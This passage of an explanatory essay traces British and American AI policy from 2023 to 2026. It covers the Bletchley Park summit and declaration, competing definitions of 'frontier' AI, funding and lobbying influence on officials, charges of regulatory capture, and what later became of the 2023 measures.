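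The British government based this approach on the economists' sense of "general-purpose". It called AI "a general purpose technology" that could matter as much as electricity, and reasoned that no single regulator could cover all its uses. It gave the example of a chatbot, which carries different risks when summarising an article than when giving medical advice. Existential risk appeared only in a box on risk assessment, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger that officials should monitor. The idea was therefore already familiar to British officials before that spring's warnings.

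Over the next seven months, ministers gave that danger far more attention. In April they announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to help Britain build and adopt its own AI. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced a global summit on AI safety. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was focused on testing the most advanced models.

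Sunak explained his reasons on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), quoting the Statement on AI Risk in full. He said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". The speech is the most direct evidence from either country linking a particular warning to a government's decisions. Sunak also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen.

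The warnings did not change Britain's position on legislation, however. Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. Instead, he said he would build up the government's ability to test models, so that companies were not "marking their own homework".

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that researchers already understood much about how AI works and how to reduce its risks. His colleague Lionel Tarassenko had the opposite complaint about the long-term dangers, warning in the University of Oxford's version of the same comments that extrapolation often gives results no better than chance.

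### The summit at Bletchley Park

About a hundred politicians, executives, academics and campaigners met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The first day had four sessions on risk, covering misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable leaps in its abilities, loss of control over it, and its effects on society. The last session covered elections, bias, crime and inequality.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, though the declaration does not use the word "extinction". They also described fairness, privacy and bias as urgent matters, but their concrete plans for shared research, safety tests and further summits dealt only with frontier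 AI.

On the second day, a smaller group agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The group included ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Mistral (UK Government, 2023), but not China. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, which made the taskforce permanent (UK Government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The institute could examine models but had no legal power to demand access to them or block their release.

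More than 100 organisations and individuals had published an open letter to Sunak on the eve of the summit, which the Trades Union Congress helped organise. They complained that he had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the summit focused too much on remote dangers described by companies that wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm included people whom an algorithm had fired or wrongly judged a bad credit risk. The summit did invite some civil society groups, but its programme supports the complaint about emphasis.

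Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made a similar argument in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether losing his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for an elderly man. Her speech shows that the two governments meant slightly different things by AI safety, although they signed the same declaration.

### From "general-purpose" to "frontier"

At Bletchley, governments defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, together with some dangerous narrow systems. Among general-purpose models, this definition covered only the products of a few companies. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already used the word "frontier" to name the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded five days after making their promises to Biden.

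Some definitions were so narrow that they left out the model that had started the debate.

| Document of 2023 | What it covered | Did it cover GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|
| British white paper, March | AI of any kind, according to its use | Yes, in each use |
| Voluntary commitments on particular models, July | Models more powerful than any yet released | No |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September | "Sophisticated general-purpose" models | Yes, by name |
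| Executive order's reporting duties, October | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Probably not |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | Models at or above the level of the most advanced | Yes |

The promises in the July text covered only new models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and other released models, so a company behind its rivals could have released several models that were not covered. For a second group of companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. This closed the gap for less advanced developers but still left out models already in use.

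There are good reasons to concentrate on the frontier. New abilities, including dangerous ones, are likely to appear first in the most capable models, and, as Altman said at the Senate hearing, a high threshold spares university researchers and small firms. But like the EU's definition of systemic risk, this approach is better suited to dangers that depend on a model's ability, such as help with designing a weapon, than to those that depend on how many people use it.

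Like critics concerned with present harms, the CBI, which represents British businesses, thought the focus too narrow. It welcomed Sunak's refusal to rush into regulation, but in response to his speech it also asked for "immediate effective governance" and help with AI adoption, which it estimated could add £38 billion to the economy by 2030 (CBI, 2023).

### Who had the government's ear?

Politico investigated how concern about catastrophic risk had reached officials. In October 2023 it reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had long supported work on existential risk. The foundation's money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that the advisers would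 shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to licences that favoured the leading companies. Horizon denied steering its advisers' work.

In December, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank, had helped draft the executive order's reporting rules. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. The report is stronger evidence of influence than similar wording or timing, because it identifies people who helped put the concern into the text. It is weaker evidence that the money determined the result, since RAND has advised American governments on national security since the 1940s and officials might have asked for its help anyway.

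In Britain, Politico described a similar network around Sunak, with links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often prioritize existential risk. The taskforce's advisers included Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. But the board was broader than one movement, and also included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a former leader of Britain's family doctors, and Yoshua Bengio. A government that wants to test AI models also needs people who know how to do it, and in 2023 many of those people worked on catastrophic risk.

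Shortly before the summit, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting "regulatory capture", which means getting a government to write rules that serve the companies it regulates. Hassabis rejected this. The charge is plausible for the licences Altman proposed, which could have kept new competitors out. It hardly fits the rules that Biden adopted, because start-ups that couldn't afford 32,000 advanced chips had nothing to report, and filing a report would add little to the expenses of a company that could.

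Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak or aiming it at the future. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials the year before that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Altman's proposal to the Senate applied to later models. A company would take this position if it sincerely feared future AI, but also if it wanted to protect its current products, so the position doesn't show which motive mattered more.

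### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A second order required officials to review every policy and regulation that had resulted from the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation ended the reporting duties after less than fifteen months, along with the instructions on jobs and civil rights.

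The threshold in Biden's order survived in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although Sunak had promised it would examine everything from bias to the most extreme risks. The American government also removed "safety" from its institute's name. The institute, which the Biden administration had announced during the Bletchley summit, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

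Mandatory safety rules for frontier models were still only proposals in Congress in late 2026. OpenAI, which signed the voluntary commitments of 2023, now argues that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and wants national requirements for testing and incident reports. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which safety advocates called weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, whereas the agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could have withdrawn a company's licence.

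The accusation of regulatory capture has also returned. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase about the legislation Amodei outlined in November, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).
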